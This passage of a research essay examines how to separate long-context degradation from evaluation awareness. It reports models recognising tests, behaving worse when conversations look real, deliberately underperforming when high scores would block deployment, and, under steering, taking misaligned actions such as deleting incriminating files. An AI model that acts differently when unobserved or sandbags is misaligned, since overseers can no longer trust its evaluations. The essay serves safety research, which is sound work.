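| 100 times as common in tests | 69% | 14% |
| 10,000 times as common in tests | 99.6% | 94% |

Length matters most in the middle row, where the other evidence is ambiguous. In the bottom row, the format leaves little doubt about whether the conversation is a test. Language models may not reason this way, but the calculation shows how length could have little effect on an exam question and a large effect on a realistic scenario.

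Short, self-contained prompts with high stakes plausibly combine cues in this way. The forum post *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes an attempt to disguise such prompts, taken from a scheming benchmark by the research organisation Apollo Research. In a typical prompt, the model learns from an internal memo that management's goal differs from its own, and that it could switch off the monitoring that enforces management's goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated the probability that these scenarios were tests at 0.90 to 0.98, compared with mostly 0.10 to 0.35 for real prompts given to agents.

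The original prompts had 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. Claude doubled their length twice, to between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, by adding context, documents and irrelevant chatter. It also softened the conflict, made the user change goals a second time and wrote in a more casual style with occasional typos. With all these edits, the estimates fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90. The post does not report the effect of length alone.

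The change is larger when measured in odds. A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.80 reduces the odds from 9:1 to 4:1, and a fall from 0.98 to 0.90 reduces them from 49:1 to 9:1. A commenter with experience of similar tests says that recent Claude models tend to give either high or low probabilities, so a modest fall near the top may bring a model meaningfully closer to a sudden drop.

Still, the content of the scenarios seems to have mattered more than their length. Claude pointed to the contradiction between the system prompt and later instructions in 97% of its explanations, and to explicit threats against the AI in 89%. The post reports that the judge stopped classifying the scenarios as tests once the rewriting no longer had to preserve the conflict. A longer prompt can surround such a conflict with ordinary material, but the conflict remains just as rare in real use. The added text may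 also have introduced new signs of artificiality, because Claude wrote it.

A side experiment by Li and colleagues provides indirect evidence for the effect of a short context. They cut real coding conversations down to the first user message and the first reply, to find out why transcripts from some models look more like tests. The scores, between 0 and 1, show how often the judges classified the transcripts as tests:

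| Model that wrote the replies | Whole conversation | First message and reply only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT models | 0.53 | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Gemini models | 0.60 | 0.67 to 0.71 |

In every family, the short version looked more like a test. But Li and colleagues didn't design the experiment to measure length, and the samples and questions may have differed between the two columns. Cutting a conversation also removes the user's follow-ups, the tool results and the signs of a real project, which may have mattered more than the number of tokens.

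### The case that long tests give themselves away

Each additional synthetic turn is another opportunity to make a mistake. If each turn has an independent 2% chance of containing something obviously artificial, about 10% of five-turn conversations will contain at least one flaw, compared with about 64% of 50-turn conversations. Subtle differences from real conversations can also accumulate. A simulated user who writes three times as much as a real one may seem plausible in the first message, but less so after twenty such messages.

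Needham and colleagues found a higher AUROC for agent tasks, which tend to have long transcripts. This is weak evidence that length helps models recognise tests, because agent tests also contain different cues, such as artificial file names.

The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 first searched normally for the answer to a question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, and only later began to suspect a test. According to the newsletter Natural20, this happened after millions of tokens and hundreds of failed attempts. The question hadn't changed, but repeated failure probably led the model to examine the question's wording. This is only one case, and the length of the run may have mattered mainly because it reflected the question's difficulty.

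Other results suggest that synthetic multi-turn conversations aren't necessarily easier to recognise than other tests. Of the 13 benchmarks for which Li and colleagues report detailed scores, Petri's conversations were classified as tests least often on average, though only by a narrow margin. Averaged over the questions chosen for each model, GPT-5.4 classified 62% of Petri's conversations as tests, Claude Opus 4.6 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 97%. GPT-5.4's rate was lower on two other benchmarks, at 53% and 58%. Petri's rates are still high, and the small difference may not be due to turn count, because Petri also avoids exam-style questions.

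*PersonaForge* (2026) describes a user simulator whose conversations annotators could not reliably distinguish from real ones. The study matched the real and simulated conversations for length, at about 6.2 user turns, and standardised their formatting. Annotators were right 51.6% of the time, judging 72% of the simulated users and 75% of the real ones to be human. These percentages are consistent with only 64 judgements on 32 transcripts, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 64%. The study doesn't show whether the simulation would stay convincing over 50 turns, or whether a language model would notice differences that people miss.

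*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* warns about differences between whole collections of conversations, but a single conversation may not show them. If a simulation stops every conversation after eight turns, a model at turn 5 has no evidence that the end is near. A developer who wants to make a model less likely to recognise a test therefore needs a history that is plausible up to the current reply.

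The effect of which model wrote the earlier replies can also be mistaken for an effect of length. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations written by the same six models. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the "test" scores. Regenerating up to nine messages at the end left this share between 8.4% and 11.3%. If Claude wrote most of the long conversations in a sample and Gemini wrote most of the short ones, the long ones would look more real because of Claude's style, even if length had no effect.

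### Judging realism in pairs

Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes another measure, the realism win rate, to avoid some of the problems with reading a model's reasoning or asking it to classify single transcripts. A judge model compares a test transcript with real ones. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge rates the test as more realistic, so a perfect imitation would score about 50%.

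The result depends on which transcript the judge reads first. In March and April 2026, Menon, working in the research programme SPAR, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 compare ten Petri transcripts about scheming and resistance to shutdown with ten WildChat conversations. Both judges found the test transcripts more realistic when they came second. The difference in win rate between the two positions was 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 points for Opus 4.5. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 described a transcript as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine research work when it came second.

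Showing every pair in both orders balances out this bias, but the results still differ from those of other measures. With both orders included, the test transcripts won 28% to 45% of comparisons when Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, and 4.4% to 7% when Opus 4.5 was. When the same judges rated each transcript separately from 0 to 10, every test transcript scored below every real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. A model in a test usually has no second transcript for comparison, so the separate ratings are closer to its situation, although the judge is still prompted to think about realism.

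The study also does not control for length. Menon cut the test transcripts off at 75,000 characters, but the WildChat conversations were shorter. The extra length may have made the tests seem more realistic, if judges associate long technical transcripts with real work, or less realistic, if they associate them with elaborate scenarios. A study of length would need to present each pair in both orders and use several length combinations, including long tests paired with equally long real conversations.

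### Awareness from turn to turn

No published study appears to track evaluation awareness by turn or context length. Existing figures are for whole transcripts, single prompts or individual replies.

The closest evidence concerns positions within one reply. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would write a particular marker. The best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks just before the model began reasoning and 0.609 at the start of its reasoning. Later in the reasoning, predictions fell to near chance on two benchmarks, but on another, one group of probes still reached about 0.70 at the end. A weaker prediction doesn't necessarily mean that awareness has faded, because the information may have moved to a form or layer that the probe can't read. Results from within one reply also can't show what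 happens between turn 1 and turn 50.

Researchers could use existing tools to track how a model's awareness of being tested changes with conversation length. They could take test and production conversations of at least 50 turns, cut copies at turns 1, 5, 20 and 50, and have the model classify each copy, which would keep the question out of the original conversation. Using the same conversations at every point would prevent a change in the sample from looking like a change in awareness. Production conversations are essential because a model might classify all long transcripts as real. It would then label fewer conversations as tests without getting better or worse at telling the two apart.

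Such an experiment could also vary when a cue appears. For example, a user might make an obviously artificial request at turn 2 and then ask 40 ordinary questions. The model might still treat the conversation as a likely test, or the ordinary turns might outweigh the early cue. The model might also make less use of the cue as the context grows, just as it can lose track of an early instruction. In that case, long-context degradation would reduce evaluation awareness, and both would contribute to any resulting change in behaviour.

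## Experiments that separate long-context degradation from test awareness

To separate long-context degradation from evaluation awareness, a tester has to vary one while keeping the other constant. This is rarely possible with logs, because models recognise most traditional tests whatever their length. An experiment can add the missing combinations, such as a long conversation that is obviously a test and a short one that looks real.

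### Crossing length with evaluation cues

The basic design has four cells, which combine two conversation lengths with either test-like or production-like cues. The tester picks a final request that makes sense by itself, such as one for a forged doctor's note, which the model should decline, and words it identically in all four cells. In the short cells this request is the first message, and in the long cells it follows forty turns of ordinary conversation. The tester counts how often the model complies in each cell.

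Let *r* be the failure rate, with S or L for a short or long conversation and T or P for test-like or production-like cues. The length effect is the change from short to long with the same cues:

*r*LT − *r*ST, or *r*LP − *r*SP.

The awareness effect is the change from test-like to production-like cues at the same length:

*r*SP − *r*ST, or *r*LP − *r*LT.

It is positive if the model behaves worse when the conversation looks real. The interaction is the difference between the awareness effects in long and short conversations:

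(*r*LP − *r*LT) − (*r*SP − *r*ST).

The possible explanations predict these failure rates:

| Explanation | Short, test-like | Short, production-like | Long, test-like | Long, production-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only long-context degradation | low | low | high | high |
| Only evaluation awareness | low | high | low | high |
| Both, independently | low | raised | raised | highest |
| Length is a sign of real use, other cues strong | low | high | low | high |
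| Length is a sign of real use, other cues weak | low | low | high | high |

Four experimental conditions can distinguish long-context degradation alone from test awareness alone. But a model that behaves as if length were a sign of real use can produce either pattern, depending on how strong the other cues are, so detecting that behaviour requires more conditions.

The following rates are invented:

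| | Test-like cues | Production-like cues | Awareness effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1% | 2% | +1 point |
| Long | 3% | 6% | +3 points |
| Length effect | +2 points | +4 points | interaction: +2 points |

A developer who compares short, recognisable tests with long production conversations sees only the 1% and the 6%. Of the 5-point gap, 2 points come from length under test-like cues, 1 from awareness in short conversations and 2 from the interaction between length and awareness, so neither factor alone accounts for most of it.

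Whether conversation length and production-like cues interact depends on the scale. The cues raise the failure rate by three times as many percentage points in long conversations as in short ones. As a ratio, they double the failure rate at both lengths, so there is no interaction on that scale. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

Rare failures require large samples. To detect a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each cell needs about

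(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

independent conversations. For 1% against 2%, that is about 2,300 per cell. An interaction involves the sampling error of all four cells. The 2-point interaction in the example also needs about 2,300 conversations per cell, but an interaction of 1 point at similar rates would need about 9,000.

### What goes into the cells

Replayed production conversations suit the production-like cells because GPT-5.2 classified only about 5% of them as tests. Testers without access to these conversations can try to simulate a deployment. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a tool on top of Petri to do this and used it to test whether Claude models would sabotage safety research.

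The tester can create the test-like cells by adding a cue to the same conversations. The cue should be equally far from the final request in the short and long cells. Otherwise the long, test-like cell could have a high failure rate just because the model had lost track of a cue forty turns back.

An explicit statement that the model is being tested is the easiest cue to add, but it doesn't reproduce what happens when a model works this out for itself. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) makes this distinction in a study of agents that write and act on stored notes about who has authorised what. The study compared no cue, the sentence "You are currently being evaluated", and a cue specific to authorisation. The effects differed between models, so a result for one model may not apply to another.

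Other parts of the prompt can change test awareness unintentionally. In scenarios that tempt agents to misbehave, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that awareness depended on the plausibility of the task rather than the realism of the scenario. Removing instructions that ask the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness, even in capable models. A tester who uses a production system prompt in one condition and a laboratory prompt in another may therefore change awareness, instructions and context length at once.

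The "awareness effect" is strictly the effect of the cues. To check whether the cues changed awareness, the tester can copy some conversations from each cell and ask the model in each copy whether it is in a test. If the answers are the same under both kinds of cue, the experiment hasn't tested awareness, even if the behavioural result is clear.

Comparing the cells as assigned is safer than sorting replies by what the model wrote about being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that models acknowledged a cue in their reasoning more often when it came from the user's message than when it came from a tool result. To check whether evaluation awareness explained this gap, the researchers sorted transcripts this way and excluded those in which the reasoning treated the interaction as a test. The gap shrank by no more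 than 0.002 for any model.

That is some evidence against spoken awareness as the cause, but the check is weak. On 11 of the 15 models, fewer than 5% of transcripts were flagged in every condition, so the exclusion removed little, and any transcripts with unspoken awareness alone stayed in. Excluding transcripts based on what the model wrote can also create selection bias, and the paper warns of this and of errors by the judge. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts*, a draft on 32,000 replies from six models, reports that the prompt's framing predicted changes in refusals more reliably than remarks in the reasoning did.

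### Removing or replacing the history

A simpler test is to move the last request of a long conversation into a new one. If the model fails just as often there, the history isn't needed to explain the failure, which may come from the request itself or the system prompt.

If the model does better in the fresh conversation, something in the history probably contributed to the worse behaviour, but the test can't separate degradation from test awareness. The fresh conversation is shorter, and it also lacks the follow-ups, tool results and digressions that made the original look real. Shortened conversations looked more like tests in the side experiment by Li and colleagues, so a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested would also do better in the fresh conversation.

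The tester can make this result more informative by adding signs of real use to the fresh conversation, such as the product's usual system prompt and tools. If copies of the model then classify that conversation as real and the model still behaves well, degradation becomes the more likely explanation. This only works if the request makes sense without the earlier conversation, unlike "Send it to the other address." A summary could supply the missing details, but it would also remind the model of them.

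Replacing the history with neutral text of equal length, as Ding and colleagues did with their coding sessions, tests whether its content matters. The possible results have different implications:

- If failures are as common after neutral text, a large number of tokens is enough to cause them.
- If they occur only after the real history, its content matters. It may have weakened the model's persona, given it bad replies to imitate or convinced it that the user is real.
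- If they become more common after neutral text, the replacement has introduced a problem of its own.

Filler text that is meant to be neutral usually affects whether a model suspects it is being tested. Forty turns of random words look like an experiment, and so do forty repetitions of "please continue". Turns from a real conversation are better if they fit together, but the padding experiments described earlier suggest trying more than one kind of text.

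### A late cue and a plain reminder

A tester can also leave a long conversation intact and add an evaluation cue just before the final request. If the model then behaves better, it may be responding to the mention of a test, or the cue may have reminded it of rules it had lost track of.

The control is a reminder of equal length that states the rules without mentioning a test. A neutral sentence, such as a remark about the time of day, shows whether any interruption helps. With invented rates, the results might look like this:

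| Added before the final request | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| Neutral sentence | 6% |
| Reminder of the rules | 4% |
| Evaluation cue | 3% |

The evaluation cue lowers the failure rate by 3 points, but the reminder alone lowers it by 2, so only the remaining 1 point suggests that mentioning a test matters in itself. Detecting that 1-point difference would take about 5,300 conversations for each version, more than twice as many as distinguishing 1% from 2%, because the rates here are higher and vary more by chance.

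Reminders can have sizeable effects without any test cue. Restating the goal reduced drift in the experiment by Dongre and colleagues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests, compared with the API without a system prompt. An experiment without a reminder-only condition would count all such improvement as an effect of test awareness.

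The reminder may itself look like a test, since users seldom recite safety rules. The tester should check for test awareness in copies of these conversations too. If the reminder raises awareness as much as the evaluation cue does, the comparison can't separate long-context degradation from test awareness.

*Value Leakage* (2026) tested the effect of an evaluation cue but did not vary conversation length. It measured how far models' own values biased their answers in a task called Donation Bet, then added an explicit note that the model was being evaluated. With the note, almost all models showed less bias and mentioned testing more often in their reasoning. The bias almost disappeared for Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

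The paper concludes that hidden awareness is unlikely to have caused the original bias, because a model that already knew it was in a test should not have reacted to the note. This argument is useful, but it assumes that awareness is all or nothing. The note could have raised the model's estimate that it was being tested from, say, 60% to 99%, or the model could have read the note as an instruction to be impartial. Comparing the note with a plain request for impartiality would have helped to separate these possibilities.

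### Harmless outcomes and reversed incentives

Degradation should also appear on tasks where a model has no reason to behave differently in a test. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a suitable task. The model receives 12 facts or rules in the first turn of a chaotic conversation designed to last up to 200 turns of roughly 500 tokens each. The researchers track how many the model still recalls or follows. The whole conversation fits into the context window, so missing text can't explain a forgotten fact.

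In all four cells of the crossed design, the tester would include facts for the model to recall. If recall falls with length to the same degree under test-like and production-like cues, the model has a long-context problem that doesn't depend on awareness. If recall is better under test-like cues, the model may be trying harder in tests, and recall is no longer a clean control.

Intact recall doesn't rule out long-context degradation, because looking up a fact is easier than using several facts together. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one model retrieved four planted facts perfectly at up to 28,000 tokens, but its success at tracking a value through six dependent steps had fallen to about 30% by 16,000 tokens.

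The harmless task should therefore require the same kind of work as the safety behaviour. Recognising that a user has become a danger to someone may require connecting remarks from several turns. A comparable harmless task could scatter clues across several turns about which of three hotels suits the user's allergies. If the model still solves that task at turn 40 but misses the danger, general degradation becomes a less likely explanation, although the two tasks may differ in difficulty.

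Another control is to reverse the incentive, which keeps the length and almost all of the wording the same. OpenAI did this in a test of deliberate underperformance. In the standard version, the model learns that it is being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. In the reversed version, scoring below the threshold will block it. During part of o3's training, various measures of evaluation awareness rose in the standard version but not in the reversed one. How often a model writes about being tested may depend on whether it has something to gain from the outcome.

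Running this control at different context lengths would help separate lost ability from deliberate underperformance, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in a short context and 65% in a long one. If the drop is the same whether or not high scores block deployment, lost ability is the natural explanation. If the drop occurs only when high scores block deployment, the model is probably underperforming on purpose and is more willing to do so in a long context.

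The same OpenAI test also shows that awareness doesn't always accompany better behaviour. Between late capability training and the release of o3, the share of samples with metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The prediction table assumes that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. For a model with a reason to do worse in tests, the low and high cells would be swapped.

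### Changing awareness inside the model

Every cue adds something to the text, so the model may react to its wording. Activation steering avoids this by changing the model's internal state while leaving the conversation as it is. Researchers first find a direction *v* in the activations that they associate with evaluation awareness. While the model reads and writes, they replace its activations *h* with

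*h* + λ*v*.

A positive λ strengthens the direction, and a negative one weakens or inhibits it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* contains one of the most detailed experiments of this kind. Anthropic tested 14 directions. It obtained four by subtracting activations for opposed sentences, such as one that describes a test and one that describes a normal conversation. The other ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts. They had labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The researchers inhibited one direction at a time, at every token, and counted misaligned actions:

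| Test | Spoken awareness without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | With awareness inhibited | Claude Sonnet 4, the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with a tempting opportunity to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Scenarios about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | no figure |

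In the tempting scenarios, all 14 directions reduced spoken awareness, but most led to misaligned actions in none or only 1–5% of cases. Ten random features, used as a control, reduced awareness less and produced no misaligned actions. This control matters because *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) identifies steering itself as a possible cause of misaligned behaviour.

The random features had the same strength as the other sparse autoencoder features, so they are a fair control for those. They are a weaker control for the four directions from opposed sentences, because Anthropic did not give those directions a standard strength. The 8–9% is also the highest result among 14 directions, and picking the highest of many noisy results tends to exaggerate the effect.

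Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depended partly on test awareness, which seems reasonable for the tempting scenarios. An earlier snapshot of the same model reacted more strongly to the steering, and in some cases it took misaligned actions more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Since the final model reacted less, Anthropic thinks its behaviour had also improved for reasons unrelated to awareness.

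Steering can cause the degradation that the experiment is meant to rule out. Anthropic tuned the steering strength by hand because weak steering did nothing and strong steering produced nonsense. It also excluded transcripts that a classifier marked as garbled. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about the deletion. Anthropic suggests that the model may have taken every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering may have impaired its reasoning. Running a harmless task of similar difficulty with the same steering would help distinguish these explanations.

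The side effects of steering are a particular problem for a study of length because the same λ may do more damage in a long conversation than in a short one. Anthropic also steered the model in multi-turn audits, using 50 instructions for a model that plays the user and sets up the scenario, and needed a lower strength to keep the output coherent. A tester who applied the same λ to all four cells could mistake the extra damage for an interaction between length and awareness, so each cell needs its own random-direction control.

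In these audits, inhibiting two of the directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. The model mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions rather than to pursue harmful goals of its own. The audits show that test awareness can affect behaviour in multi-turn conversations, but they did not compare the same request at different turns, so they do not show whether the effect increases with conversation length.

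Results for a later model can be interpreted in two ways. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that inhibiting test awareness modestly increased that model's cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other tests. The model may be less safe in real use than in testing. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would also protect it in real use. The newsletter's author thinks it should not be hard to find out which is true. One way would be to replay real users' misuse attempts with and without steering that inhibits the suspicion. If the model suspects a test in those too, and complies more often when the suspicion is inhibited, that would support the second interpretation.

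A direction may also represent something other than awareness. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b along features related to sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering along features related to scheming. The researchers reported no results for the settings at which more than 10% of the model's outputs were invalid code. If the model's representations of awareness and sycophancy overlap, steering one probably changes the other, so a change in behaviour can't be attributed to awareness alone.

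A change in what a model says about tests also does not imply a change in how safely it acts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that steering towards evaluation raised a judge's score for stated awareness of being tested by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. Steering the other way had little room to lower the score, because at least 93.9% of each model's unsteered replies already scored 0. At high steering strengths, Qwen3-32B sometimes returned empty responses. Without steering, the internal signal barely predicted which replies would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. The study did not measure safety behaviour.

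Published findings on how test awareness affects behaviour vary in size and direction. OpenAI states that o3's remarks about alignment tests causally influenced how often it misbehaved. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, Goodfire and UK AISI found that verbalised test awareness makes open-weight models look safer than they are. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalises this awareness much more than earlier models, but with only modest effects on behaviour so far. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, which steers open-weight models towards and away from awareness, warns that a model may also comply more readily with harmful requests in a test because its actions seem to have no real consequences.

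### When length is itself the cue

Long-context degradation and test awareness are hardest to separate when a model behaves worse because it takes a long conversation as a sign of real use. Awareness then mediates the effect of length on behaviour, and the context may not have impaired the model's abilities.

Suppose that a model suspects a test exactly as strongly as the ideal reader in the earlier Bayesian example. It fails in 1% of replies when it believes it is in a test and in 5% when it believes the conversation is real, and length has no other effect on it. If *P* is the probability it assigns to being tested, its failure rate is

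*P* × 1% + (1 − *P*) × 5%.

| Other cue | Short conversation | Long conversation | Length effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 5.0% | +0.1 points |
| 100 times as common in tests | 2.2% | 4.4% | +2.2 points |
| 10,000 times as common in tests | 1.0% | 1.2% | +0.2 points |

These invented rates show why length matching can mislead. Suppose the developer's tests are short and contain the medium-strength cue, while production conversations are long and contain no cue. The failure rate is 2.2% in the tests and 5.0% in production. When the developer lengthens the tests, their failure rate rises to 4.4%. Evaluation awareness causes the whole gap in this example, but length seems to explain about four fifths of it, and awareness looks like a minor problem because matching by length has removed most of its effect.

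The longer tests would still forecast better, since their failure rate is closer to the rate in production. But the developer would misidentify the cause and might try to improve the model's memory for instructions, which would not help.

Testing short and long conversations at three levels of cue strength can help separate degradation from test awareness. If length matters only as evidence of real use, it should have the most effect when the other evidence is ambiguous and hardly any when that evidence clearly points either way. Ordinary degradation should raise the failure rate at every level, though not necessarily by the same amount. Two of the six conditions are particularly informative. A short conversation with convincing signs of real use shows whether the model misbehaves without a long context. Placing an unmistakable test cue next to the final request in a long conversation shows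 whether the model can still behave well despite the length.

The tester should also measure test awareness in all six cells. If the length-as-evidence explanation is right, the model's suspicion that it is being tested should fall as conversations get longer, most steeply at the medium cue strength. Restoring that suspicion should then restore good behaviour. In the example, a strong late cue would reduce the failure rate in long conversations from 4.4% to 1.2%, while a reminder of the rules would do little. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness in the same conversations should have a similar effect to the late cue. If suspicion stays constant while failures increase with length, degradation is the better explanation.

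Searching the reasoning for mentions of tests is a poor measure here, because a model that believes it is deployed has little reason to say so. In the discussion of Aranguri's *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, one participant notes that models usually don't express this belief clearly. Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote that a request was genuine, but mostly after it had expressed doubts. OpenAI found that none of the confirmed cases of metagaming in its samples of real traffic showed awareness of the deployment environment. So if a model never mentions a test in a long conversation, it may be convinced the user is real, or it may never have considered the question.

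Models with a known, harmless sign of test awareness could help validate the method. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, from a small project at UK AISI, uses models that other researchers had trained to believe they should write Python type hints when being evaluated. Type hints are optional labels in program code, so their excess use can indicate awareness that the model doesn't express in words. A tester could run such a model through the six cells and see whether it writes fewer type hints as the context grows. The model would also need a second trained habit, unrelated to tests, as a control, since a long context might weaken any trained habit.

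### What remains undecidable

Anthropic states that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and doesn't always verbalise it. Researchers can still study unspoken awareness if a probe can detect it or a cue changes the model's behaviour, but studying it is difficult when neither is the case.

Two models could both start to fail more often after 50,000 tokens for different reasons. Model A loses track of its rules, while model B treats any context of that length as real use and ignores every test cue and reminder. If cues and reminders don't help model A either, both models will have the same failure rate in every test condition. Running more conversations of the same kind would not separate them, because the data are equally likely under both explanations.

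The pattern of failures offers some evidence about their cause. If model B behaves badly only where it has something to gain, and solves equally difficult harmless tasks at 100,000 tokens, lost ability is a poor explanation for the bad behaviour. But degradation can also be selective. A long context could weaken a model's refusals while leaving its writing and programming intact, because refusals may depend more on an instruction given much earlier in the context.

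In some cases, it may be unclear what counts as test awareness. Suppose a developer trained a model to behave safely only in conversations of up to 20,000 tokens. The model might behave less safely in longer conversations because it learned that they are never graded, or because it failed to extend its good behaviour to a situation it never practised, which would count as long-context degradation. If the model has no detectable representation of tests, both explanations predict the same behaviour in every conversation in the experiment.

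The two models may still differ in conversations that nobody has tried. A model that believes long conversations are unobserved might behave better once it learns that its developer reviews them, while a model that never learned to apply its rules in long conversations would need training on long contexts. A developer who can't tell which model it has can train on long contexts and repeat the measurement. An improvement would not identify the model, because the training could have taught it to apply its rules in long conversations or could have taught it that those conversations are graded too.
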